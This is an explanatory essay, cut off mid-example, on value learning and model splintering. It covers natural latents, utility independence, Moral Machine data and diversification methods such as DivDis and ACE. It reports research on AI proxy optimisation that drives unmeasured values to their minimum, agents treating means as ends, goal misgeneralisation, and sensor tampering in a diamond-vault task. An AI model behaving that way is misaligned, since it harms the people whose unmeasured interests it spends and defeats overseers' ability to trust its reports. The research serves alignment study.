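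Value learning most clearly breaks the condition that nobody selects unusual states. A physicist can ignore the possibility that all the air in a room will gather in one half, because with even 100 molecules the chance is about one in 10^30 for a given half. But a machine that pursues a value searches for states in which that value is exceptionally high, and it may be able to bring them about even if they are rare among all possible states.

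Suppose a machine scores a million equally good plans, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. A plan picked at random has an average error of zero, but the plan with the highest score has an error of about 4.9 points. With a billion plans, this rises to about 6.1. Larger numbers made the summary more accurate in the coin example, but choosing from more plans makes the chosen plan's score less accurate. The error grows slowly here because large normal errors are very rare, and it can grow much faster if extreme errors are more common.

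A summary can stay reliable even when the state it describes was selected rather than reached by chance. A refrigerator keeps its contents in a state that would hardly ever arise by chance in a warm kitchen, but the gas laws still work inside it because its compressor changes pressure and volume without controlling individual molecules. A summary becomes unreliable when someone can control the details it omits. A person turning coins over by hand can spell out a message while keeping exactly half of them heads. Similarly, a machine that judges a society by average income could keep the average high while doing something terrible to a few people.

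Armstrong suggested comparing two models by how well they correspond in typical environments. This is reasonable for gases, but a powerful machine may take us into atypical environments. The analogy with physics is therefore safer for a machine that makes modest changes than for one that optimises as hard as it can.

### Where physics has trouble

Physicists cannot always simplify a system, even when nobody is optimising it. At a critical point, distant parts of a material become strongly correlated. For example, a fluid turns milky near the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, because its density fluctuates over distances comparable to the wavelength of light. Simple averaging works badly here, but renormalisation works well, as in the magnet that Machta and colleagues simulated. Renormalisation uses a different kind of regularity, the similarity between patterns at different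 scales. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for values.

Spin glasses are magnets with conflicting couplings. Suppose three spins can each point up or down, and every pair has lower energy when the two spins point in opposite directions. At least one pair must then point the same way, and six of the eight arrangements tie for the lowest energy. A large spin glass has an enormous number of very different arrangements with nearly the lowest energy. Physicists can still predict its energy per spin well, but finding the lowest-energy arrangement may take impossibly long, and a real sample's final arrangement depends on its history.

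Human values may resemble this more than they resemble a gas. Armstrong expects anyone who tries to formalise our values to find huge contradictions between different parts of them. He also thinks that if people discarded the concept of legal equality and built something new from their urges toward fairness, they might not arrive at anything close to the present concept. Several ways of settling our values could then be about equally good but very different, so an average of them might be worse than any one.

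Chaos limits some predictions more than others. Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so if they double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. But climate averages can be predicted much further ahead than individual storms. Armstrong's suggestion to treat a chaotic process as noise works for a value that depends on such averages, but is less helpful if the value depends on where one storm goes.

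### Do different observers use the same summaries?

All of this depends on choosing a good summary. The number of heads helps someone betting on the total, but not someone betting on whether the first two coins match. A machine might likewise summarise the world in a way that omits what people care about. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, argues that this should be uncommon. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts summarise the information about some part of the world that is relevant far away, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same concepts. Even *Abstractions are not Natural*, an online essay against the hypothesis, describes these abstractions as relatively low-dimensional summaries useful for prediction.

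Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem that supports part of this idea. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a die. Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Agreement on observables: both models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
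- Mediation: in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known, so the latent explains everything they have in common.

Call Alice's latent Λ. It is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either part of the world alone determines it, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. By the theorem, Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept under different names.

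The proof starts from redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ both contain the value of Alice's latent, Λ. Everything they share has to go through Bob's latent, so his latent must contain that value too. For the converse, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine its value.

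Temperature is their main example. Any moderately large chunk of a gas in equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and because of chaos, distant chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell calculate the effect of these errors for an example in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and takes the median of each batch. The second batch usually reveals the first median, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, mostly from coins that are almost fair. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first median to within about 0.12 bits.

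Natural latents could help with model splintering, because a concept that meets the conditions carries over to any later theory that also meets them. Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that shared concepts are common. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. But Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent does not always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined from each part of the world in question, and the parts are independent given that quantity.

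Observations often give only a rough idea of a latent. In the comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a reader imagines that temperature affects both whether a mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Neither reveals the exact temperature, but if both change at about the same temperature, each reveals whether the actual temperature is above or below that point. The 2025 post offered a proof that a rough shared latent always implies a coarser one that either observation nearly determines, but one step turned out to be invalid. The authors announced a new proof a year later.

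The assumption of agreement has been harder to relax. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from the same research programme, describes a communication channel with a million-bit input. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2^50. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits on a standard measure, but Alice's natural latent contains the whole message and Bob's contains nothing.

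The post partly repairs the problem by constructing the latents differently, which brings Alice and Bob within about 100 bits of each other on what each value of the latent implies about the message. The post also derives a general bound, but calls this bound mediocre because it weakens as the number of variables grows. Some readers replied that Alice and Bob really do have very different views of the channel, and that a little evidence sometimes should change people's concepts. That is a good defence of the theory as an account of prediction, but it is less reassuring for value learning, where a small update could leave a machine with a value defined in terms of a concept it no longer uses.

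The example of death shows how the guarantee can fail. Before heart surgery, death behaved much like a natural latent over hearts and brains, since either one was enough to tell whether a person had died. Surgery removed this redundancy, and a model that included surgery made different predictions from one that did not. The theorem covers changes of theory that preserve the old predictions, but model splintering often happens because those predictions fail.

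Sharing concepts also does not settle what to value. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents natural latents as a way to connect a neural network's internal model with a human's, and discusses value learning as one use. A good translation would make it easier to tell a machine which things our values concern, but it would not exclude Filan's flipped preference, because the length of the blockchain is also easy to translate. Thousands of computers store copies of the ledger, and any up-to-date copy is enough to work out the length, so it is easier to determine than happiness.

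## Which features can be left out?

On AXRP, Armstrong narrowed the problem by pointing out that hardly anyone cares about blockchains for their own sake. A machine therefore doesn't need to work out what "blockchain" should mean in some strange future. It only has to extrapolate the concepts that human values are closely tied to.

Filan replied that the machine would still have to decide what to do about his bank balance when the blockchain got longer. Armstrong thought this was mostly a question of fact. People want money for what it gives them, so the machine should find out which values make them want a high balance, and the rest depends on how banks and blockchains work. Filan was not fully satisfied, because those values might also change with the length of the blockchain. Still, Armstrong's suggestion probably shortens the list, since a person's many practical wishes are likely to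 come from fewer underlying values.

A feature can be left out of someone's values without being hidden from the machine. Filan objected that a machine able to observe the whole world would find out about blockchains anyway. Armstrong answered that the machine is "allowed to think anything". For example, it might use the length of the blockchain to predict electricity demand without making that length part of its goals.

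It is hard to decide which features belong in the values. Filan's two examples, one more block and the loss of everyone's consciousness, can each be a single yes-or-no variable in a model of the world. The size of the physical change doesn't distinguish them either, since an anaesthetic can remove consciousness while leaving most of the body as it was. That leaves the human judgement Armstrong relied on, and programmers may make such judgements without noticing. Armstrong's example was a filter that treats every article written as a list as likely clickbait. Clickbait attracts people's attention without being good for them, so the programmer has built in an opinion about what is good for people.

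A feature can matter by itself, or it can change how much other features matter. The length of the blockchain doesn't matter in either way. Consciousness matters by itself and also greatly changes how much other features matter, because comfort and friendship seem to be worth little if nobody experiences them. The number of candidates depends heavily on how common it is for one feature to change how much others matter.

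### What independence saves

Suppose ten features matter, each with three levels: low, medium and high. If each contributes to the total independently, a machine needs 21 numbers, one for the state in which every feature is low and two per feature for the effect of raising it to medium or high. If every combination can have its own value, the machine needs 3^10, or 59,049, numbers. Between these extremes, features might interact only in pairs, or in groups of up to three.

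| Which features can interact | Numbers needed for ten features | Numbers needed for eleven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 23 |
| Pairs | 201 | 243 |
| Pairs and triples | 1,161 | 1,563 |
| Any group | 59,049 | 177,147 |

An eleventh feature triples the last row but adds only two numbers to the first. The explosion that worried Filan therefore occurs only if the values let any features interact. Limiting interactions helps even when all the features matter, whereas sparse values help because some features don't.

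Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out when such savings are legitimate in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard text of multi-attribute utility theory, which studies choices that involve several goals at once. Three of the conditions are:

- **Preferential independence:** the way someone trades some features off against each other doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. For example, the extra rent someone would pay for a shorter commute is the same whatever the size of the flat.
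- **Utility independence:** someone's preferences among gambles on some features don't depend on the fixed levels of the rest.
- **Additive independence:** someone's preferences among gambles depend only on the odds for each feature separately, and not on which outcomes occur together.

If preferential independence holds for every group of features, and at least three features matter, then (given some technical conditions) you can rank all outcomes that are certain by adding up points for each feature. Ranking gambles this way requires a stronger condition, called additive independence. Suppose one coin toss gives you either both health and wealth or neither, and another gives you either health alone or wealth alone. Both give you a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth, so additive independence requires you to be indifferent between them. But many people would choose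 the second to avoid ending up with neither.

Someone like that can still satisfy utility independence. If this holds for every group of features, the total utility U is either additive or has the form

1 + kU = (1 + k k₁u₁)(1 + k k₂u₂) … (1 + k kₙuₙ),

where each uᵢ is the utility of one feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and kᵢ is its weight. The constant k describes how the features interact. If it is negative, one good partly makes up for the lack of another, and if it is positive, they are worth more together. This takes 22 numbers for the ten features, only one more than the additive form.

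Filan's flipped preference violates all three conditions, since the ranking of bank balances reverses at a certain block. A machine that assumed any of these conditions across all features could not represent the flip. The additive form would handle consciousness badly, because switching it off would only subtract a fixed number of points, and enough art and money could make up for the loss. The multiplicative form does better, because when k is large and positive, a feature near zero removes almost all the value of the others.

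### Values that do not add up

Philosophers have long doubted that values can simply be added together. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes organic unities. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, as does mere consciousness, but that consciousness of a beautiful object has a great deal. He also thought that adding one bad thing to another could improve the whole, as when a wrongdoer suffers a deserved punishment.

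Shelly Kagan's 1988 article "The Additive Fallacy" criticises a common way of testing whether a feature matters, which is to compare two cases that differ only in that feature. For example, one man drowns a child for an inheritance, and another finds the child drowning and lets it happen for the same reason. Both seem equally wicked, so some philosophers have concluded that the difference between killing and letting die never matters in itself. Kagan replied that this follows only if each feature makes the same contribution in every case. Another feature might act as a multiplier and reduce the difference to nothing in some cases but not in others. Self-defence may do this, since it can make killing an attacker as permissible as failing to save one.

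Kagan's point is a warning for a machine that learns by asking questions. If it asks whether a new feature matters in one situation and is told "no", it has learned only about that situation. If situations also vary in ten other yes-or-no features, the answer could still be "yes" in any of the 1,023 other combinations of those features.

Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). His holism about reasons is the view that a feature can be a reason for something in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but perhaps not if you discover they stole it from a library. Reasons for belief can work the same way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look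 blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

The drug example is a real sign flip, so a machine should not exclude all sign flips. But anyone who knows what the drug does can see why the reason reverses, whereas in Filan's example nobody can say why a certain block should reverse the value of money.

Several replies would make the problem smaller. One is to describe the features more precisely. If the reason was always to return a book to its rightful owner, it never changed, because the thief isn't the owner. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that holism is compatible with general principles, because a principle can include its own exceptions. Pleasure, for instance, might count in favour of an action except when it is pleasure in someone's suffering. Dancy himself allows for default reasons, which count unless something switches them off. These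 replies make it plausible that a manageable number of interactions would be enough, but they don't establish how many interactions people actually use.

### Moral judgements about driverless cars

One large source of evidence is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from over 200 countries made about 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should kill. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses the 15,226,477 of those choices that were between two groups of pedestrians. Each group could be any mix of 20 types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor and a dog. The dilemmas also varied in which group was in the car's path and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

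Their additive starting model gave each type of character a value, added the values on each side, and subtracted penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve. With 22 parameters, it correctly predicted 75.6% of choices in dilemmas outside its training data. A neural network with over 3,000 parameters, free to combine features in any way, predicted 76.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so the additive model achieved about 95% of the network's improvement over chance.

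The researchers then looked for dilemmas where the two models disagreed most, added features by hand to correct the simpler one, and repeated the process. After four rounds it matched the network's 76.8%. It then had about 210 weights, most of them for combinations of a comparison, such as old versus young, with the crossing signal or the position of the car. They found several clear interactions:

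- **Humans and animals:** when the car was heading for a human crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally, the additive model often predicted that people would let the human die, because its two penalties outweighed the difference in value. In one dilemma it predicted that 70% would do so, but only 30% did. The researchers added a rule favouring humans over animals, and then had to make an exception for criminals.
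- **Children and responsibility:** adding a woman to both sides of a choice between a girl and an old woman should change nothing in an additive model. When the girl was crossing illegally in the car's path, people saved her side 66% of the time without the extra woman but only 53% with her. When the girl was crossing legally, the figures were 89% and 87%. People seemed to excuse children who broke the law alone.
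- **The benefit of the doubt:** with no crossing signal, people treated a woman in the car's path about halfway between someone crossing legally and someone crossing illegally. They saved a man in the same position only 19% of the time, although the halfway point was 39%.

They tested all three in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 people. All eight predictions for the third held. For the second, three of the four predicted differences and seven of the eight predicted non-differences held, although a supplementary table gives the percentages in the opposite direction, perhaps because its column labels are swapped. The test of the first confirmed that people save criminals from the car less often than other humans when the alternative is a dog. But a lower value for criminals would explain that without any interaction, so the evidence for a special exception comes mainly from the model.

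The number of interactions depends on the vocabulary. To a person, "humans versus animals" is one comparison, but Agrawal and colleagues point out that it is at least a twenty-way interaction between the original features, because whether it applies depends on which types are present. An automatic search started from 1,562 features, including pairs and triples, and discarded the unimportant ones. The remaining 181 gave an accuracy of 75.8%, barely better than the original 22 numbers. A machine that already has the concept of an animal needs to learn one weight, while a machine without it might face an intractable search. This supports the philosophers who answered holism by redescribing the features.

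Structure also gave some protection against bad data. In one dilemma, over 99% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas, 11% to 26% of participants chose to kill the humans. A table with a separate entry for every combination would have recorded the odd result as a human value.

These results are encouraging for familiar features, but the experiment's designers chose the 20 types and built in several of the comparisons that later improved the model. The test dilemmas were also new combinations of old features, so they can't show whether a feature nobody had considered, such as the loss of consciousness, would interact with the rest. And although the additive model's average accuracy was near that of the best model, it got a whole class of life-and-death choices wrong.

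### What a wrong omission costs

A machine that acts on an incomplete list of features can do more harm than one that only predicts choices, because it may use up whatever the list leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a model where a human delegates all action to a robot. A state of the world s has L attributes, and the human wants more of each. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C increases with every attribute. The human gives the robot a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy's value until it approaches the highest possible.

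"Consequences of Misaligned AI" first proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's proxy utility function ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

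Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at about 6.8 each, and nothing can fall below zero. True utility is then about 17.6. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, true utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. True utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start. Optimizing the incomplete proxy raises true utility at first, so early success is poor evidence that a feature can safely be left out.

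The floor of zero limits the loss in this example. A second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. For any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually pushes the human below it if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every increasing proxy exactly when the possible states above any given level of utility form a compact set. Roughly, compactness here means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

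Diminishing returns are one way to meet this condition. They suffice if utility and resource costs are both additive, the gain in utility per unit of resources never rises as an attribute grows and eventually approaches zero, and every attribute always has at least some minimum marginal cost. Armstrong relied on diminishing returns to make compromises between values acceptable. In this model, diminishing returns make an omission more dangerous, because the robot keeps accepting ever larger losses in one attribute for tiny gains in another.

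The theorem also holds when values don't interact. If values are additive, a machine can learn about each feature separately, but that doesn't make it safe to ignore one, because all the features compete for the same resources.

The theorem's assumption of such competition is a strong one, because some good things help to produce others. A factory owner who cares only about output still has to keep the workers alive, so their lives are protected even if the proxy leaves them out, but only until machines can replace the workers. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises without limit and that the proxy never changes. It doesn't apply to omitting features the human doesn't care about, such as the length of the blockchain, because every attribute in the model is something the human cares about.

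Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider three remedies. In one, the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, so any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard to do for a large and unknown set of attributes. It also partly brings back the original problem, since a machine that avoided changing anything would be useless, and one that ignores some changes has to identify which ones to ignore.

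Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacted, so the safest policy is to switch it off at once. Updating works better if the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only as much as it needs to raise the proxy. The human can then choose the J attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resources. Any small improvement in this proxy also improves true utility, as long as the human updates the list before the robot has changed the world too much.

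In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right two attributes to start with because they are scarce. Once all four attributes equal 5, the human should stop the system. The features that matter most therefore change as the machine acts, and omitting a feature can be safe at first but dangerous later. The third remedy combines regular updates with protection of the omitted attributes. The human always picks the attributes with the highest and lowest return on resources, and the world converges to the best possible state.

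All these remedies assume that the list will be incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) defends this assumption by comparing reward functions with contracts. Nobody can write a contract that covers every eventuality, so the parties often leave gaps and expect a third party, such as a court, to fill them later with better information. Another option is to limit how hard a system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several studies that discuss this, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's.

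A machine can also go wrong by including a feature it should have left out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through a useful intermediate state to reach its real goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward M, but the agent then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy reward for the intermediate state is even a twentieth of M, the agent gets more reward on average by staying there forever. Money is an everyday example of such a means, so Armstrong had good reason to ask what people want from a high bank balance before extrapolating their wish for one.

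### Is value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, holds that human value is fragile, meaning that a future could lose nearly all its worth if a machine's goals lacked just one component of human values. A machine without our dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another might value the feeling of discovery but not care whether anyone had discovered anything. A third might share all our values except the value of subjective experience, and fill the universe with achievements that nobody could enjoy. This last case resembles Filan's example of switching off everyone's consciousness.

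This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, but these examples depend on interactions as well as on competition for resources. The recommendation example shows the difference if true utility is the product of the four attributes instead of their sum:

| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Loss if utility is a sum | Loss if utility is a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 each | 5 each | none | none |
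| 6 each | 3.7 each | 3% | 19% |
| 7.1 each | 0 each | 29% | 100% |

If value is the product of the features, the same proxy and the same resources lead to a worthless result, but a system that stops early still keeps most of the value.

Critics of the fragility thesis argue that slightly wrong values lead to disaster only under extreme optimisation, and that nobody has shown that every powerful machine would optimise so hard. For example, a machine with a slightly wrong idea of honesty might behave almost exactly like an honest one in ordinary circumstances. Values also differ in how many resources they take to satisfy. A machine with the goal of making at least one paperclip leaves nearly everything to us, whereas one with the goal of making as many as possible leaves nothing. These are good objections to the claim that any error is fatal, but they are less comforting if companies and governments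 compete to build machines that optimise as hard as they can.

Other critics doubt that all the complexity in human brains is part of our values. An involuntary tic or a susceptibility to gambling affects how someone behaves, but they might be glad to lose it. One critic compared values with the roughly 8,000-part evaluation function of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. If someone deleted the function, engineers could build an equally good one from the single aim of winning at chess. But people may care about the parts themselves, as a player might love elegant combinations even when a dull move wins faster.

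The dispute depends partly on which features are means and which are ends, and people sometimes disagree about which are which. Some readers of Yudkowsky's argument were not convinced that a universe replaying one excellent experience would be worthless, so a machine that asked people whether it could leave out boredom would get conflicting answers.

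## Can a learner find the right candidate?

A machine can choose the right candidate only if that candidate is among those it considers. Armstrong said on AXRP that people often think his work is about choosing between extrapolations, but that one of the bigger challenges is having the right one as a candidate. He gave the example of a machine trained on videos of happy people. If it is already deciding between making more such videos and making real people happy, most of the problem is solved, because someone can tell it which they meant or it can compromise between the two. Ordinary machine learning usually produces only one candidate, which may be the wrong one.

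Armstrong expected a machine with a good model of the world to find the real-happiness candidate without much trouble. The candidate about videos fits the training data best, but happy people are a much more natural explanation of the videos than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He said he believed this strongly but had not proved it. Filan pointed out that the machine would also have to filter out the crazy candidates.

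### What unlabelled examples add

In Armstrong's task, a learner must sort pictures of two zeros from pictures of two ones, and it could use any of hundreds of curves as the distinguishing feature. The labels give it no reason to group these curves into a top digit and a bottom digit, as people do, rather than in some other way.

New pictures can give such a reason, even without labels. If many of them show a zero above a one or a one above a zero, the top and bottom digits can differ, and the machine needs a candidate for each. If the new pictures instead join the left half of a zero to the right half of a one, the useful features are halves of digits. If there are 200 curves but the new pictures only mix whole digits, the 200 rules that each use one curve give just two different sets of answers, so the machine can treat them as two candidates.

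Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) take the same approach in general terms in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, treating two classifiers as equivalent if both give the same answers on every unlabelled example. This replaces an infinite set of rules with a finite set of possible answers and directs the search towards differences that matter in the new situations.

In another of Armstrong's examples, the training pictures show smiling people with the word "happy" written on the image and unsmiling people with the word "sad". A machine rewarded for "happy" pictures could be responding to either the face or the word. The difference matters once the machine can change the writing, because it can then put "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling. Mismatched pictures show that there are two candidates, but not which one the programmers wanted.

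CoinRun is a platform game in which the player wins by reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the far right, and agents generally learned to go right. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still went right instead of going to it. Each agent had one candidate that fitted all its training games, and nothing in those games had led it to form another.

### Training classifiers to disagree

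Several methods use unlabelled examples to produce more than one candidate. They train two or more classifiers to label the labelled examples correctly but to give different answers from each other on at least some unlabelled ones.

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis. It works as follows:

1. The programmer builds one neural network with several "heads", output layers that share the rest of the network but each give their own answer.
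2. On labelled examples, every head receives the usual penalty for mistakes.
3. On unlabelled examples, each pair of heads receives a penalty for mutual information, which measures how much one head's answers tell us about the other's. The penalty is zero if the answers are statistically independent. An optional extra penalty stops a head from giving nearly every example the same answer.
4. A person labels a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and the programmer keeps the most accurate head.

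Independence between heads is a better aim than total disagreement, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another relies on exactly the same feature and so adds nothing.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds with water or land in the background. They removed the mismatched pictures from the labelled data, so that bird and background were perfectly correlated. They then measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background a classifier handles worst. DivDis reached 82.4%. Two networks trained independently reached only 36.0%, even though the researchers chose between them in the same way. This is good evidence for Armstrong's claim, since choosing was of little use when neither network had learned about birds. The researchers also found that, on another task, one label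 was enough to identify the better head.

*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called D-BAT that trains classifiers one after another. The first gets ordinary training. The second is trained on the same labels, with an added penalty of −log p on each unlabelled example, where p is the probability that the two classifiers give different answers. The penalty falls from about 4.6 when p is 0.01 to about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If the first classifier recognises objects by their texture, the penalty pushes the second to use something else, such as shape. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both classifiers at once, but found it unstable.

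Armstrong is a co-author of a third method, ACE, which Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) present in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Aligned AI, his company, partly funded the work. ACE only asks for disagreement on some of the unlabelled examples. With two heads, it repeats these steps:

1. For each unlabelled example, calculate the probability that head 1 answers "no" and head 2 answers "yes", and the probability of the reverse.
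2. For each of these two patterns, select the examples where it is most probable.
3. Train the heads to give those answers more confidently on the selected examples, and leave the other unlabelled examples alone.

Small initial differences between the heads therefore grow into different concepts. The number of examples selected depends on the mix rate, which is the fraction of unlabelled examples on which the concepts really disagree. The user has to supply a lower bound for the mix rate.

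Suppose there are 100 unlabelled pictures of faces, half of them smiling, and the word on the picture doesn't match the expression in ten of them, five smiling and five not. The right pair of classifiers, one for faces and one for words, disagrees on those ten. D-BAT would penalise this pair heavily for agreeing on the other 90. DivDis would penalise it too, because one classifier's answer predicts the other's nine times in ten. The two would have to disagree on about 50 pictures to be independent. ACE with a lower bound of 10% requires only five disagreements of each kind, so the right pair incurs no penalty.

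Daniels and colleagues prove the corresponding general result for two concepts:

| Method | When the right pair has the lowest possible penalty |
|---|---|
| DivDis | The concepts are statistically independent, which usually means they disagree on about half the examples |
| D-BAT | The concepts disagree on every example |
| ACE | Each kind of disagreement is at least as common as its lower bound |

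This condition is useful but weak, as Daniels and colleagues acknowledge. Ordinary training also gives the right pair the lowest possible penalty, since both classifiers fit the labels, but it gives the same penalty to many wrong pairs. ACE's search is narrower partly because it trains the classifiers to give confident answers, which pushes the boundary between "yes" and "no" into gaps where there are few examples. This helps only if the boundaries of human concepts lie in such gaps, an assumption that Daniels and colleagues defend by appealing to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

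In tests on six datasets with perfectly correlated labels, the methods' results roughly matched the predictions in the table. D-BAT did best when the two concepts disagreed on every unlabelled example, and DivDis did best when they disagreed on half. ACE with a lower bound of 10% outperformed the other methods at a mix rate of 10%. With a lower bound of 50%, it outperformed them at all mix rates of 50% or more but did badly at lower rates.

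### ACE on Waterbirds

Daniels and colleagues also used the original Waterbirds dataset, where some labelled birds appear against the wrong background. They gave all methods labels for the birds only. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Method | Birds, average | Birds, worst group | Backgrounds, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 | 63.1 ± 2.9 |
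| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 72.9 ± 1.3 |
| ACE, lower bound 10% | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 3.6 |
| ACE, lower bound 50% | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 90.7 ± 1.1 |

ACE with the 50% bound has the highest score in every column, but its lead over DivDis on birds is smaller than the spread in DivDis's results. Its lead on backgrounds is much clearer. Nobody had labelled the backgrounds, so an accuracy of 90.7% suggests that ACE's other head had found a second concept.

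With the 10% bound, ACE was hardly better than ordinary training on the worst group. In the version of Waterbirds with perfectly correlated labels, birds and backgrounds disagree in about half the unlabelled pictures, so 10% is a correct but very loose lower bound. D-BAT's poor result improved partly when the researchers also supplied labels for the backgrounds. Its average accuracy on birds rose to 89.6%, although its worst-group accuracy was still only about 50%. All these figures depend on the true test labels to decide which head stands for which concept, so they measure whether the right candidate was present, but not whether anyone could pick it out without those labels.

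Daniels and colleagues name two fundamental limitations, the first of which is sensitivity to the lower bound. They suggest trying many bounds and taking the highest one that doesn't noticeably increase the penalty on held-out data. This worked very well on artificial pictures and moderately well on realistic ones, but they had used the test results to help choose the cut-off. The second limitation is that disagreement alone doesn't always produce the intended concept, because the heads can learn to disagree about something unrelated while still fitting the labels.

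They also tried a task that is closer to value learning. A model predicts whether something good has happened, such as a diamond staying safe in a vault, from examples that include sensor reports. The sensors are always accurate in the trusted examples, so "the diamond is safe" and "the sensors report that it is safe" are two candidates with the same labels there. In the other examples, an agent may have tampered with the sensors. On the diamond task, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method on a standard measure of how well a method ranks real successes above fake ones. The best method also used information about when the sensors contradicted each other. But the researchers gave ACE extra information too, namely that tampering never occurs when the outcome is good, which left only one possible kind of disagreement between the candidates. The bound they gave it also matched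 the actual share of fake cases, about 10%.

### More than two concepts

Most of these results concern two concepts, and ACE's main benchmarks never use more. F yes-or-no concepts have 2^F combinations of answers. The concepts all agree in two combinations, so ACE's penalty is a sum over the other 2^F − 2, which is two patterns of disagreement for two concepts and 1,022 for ten. If the user sets a total lower bound of 50% and divides it evenly, as ACE does by default, each of the 1,022 patterns must appear in about one picture in 2,000. Some patterns might never appear, and then the right set of classifiers is no longer guaranteed to have the lowest penalty. A variant of ACE pools the patterns, so it doesn't need every one to appear, but the researchers tested it only on two concepts.

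DivDis and D-BAT avoid this growth by comparing classifiers in pairs, and ten classifiers make only 45 pairs. But even when every pair differs as much as these methods require, the set can still lack a good classifier.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a network can represent any rule, the evidence leaves open all q^|D| ways to label a set D of |D| new examples with q possible labels. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning under a distribution shift.) The hope behind DivDis and D-BAT is that candidates spread evenly over these labelings will include one close to the truth.

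Their second proposition concerns two labels. It states that there can be 2|D| − 1 candidates such that any two agree on at most half of the new examples, yet none labels more than half of them correctly. We can check this by hand for two new examples, where the formula gives three candidates. Let the correct labels be "good" for both examples. The three candidates are:

- Good for the first and bad for the second, which is half right.
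- Bad for the first and good for the second, which is also half right.
- Bad for both, which is entirely wrong.

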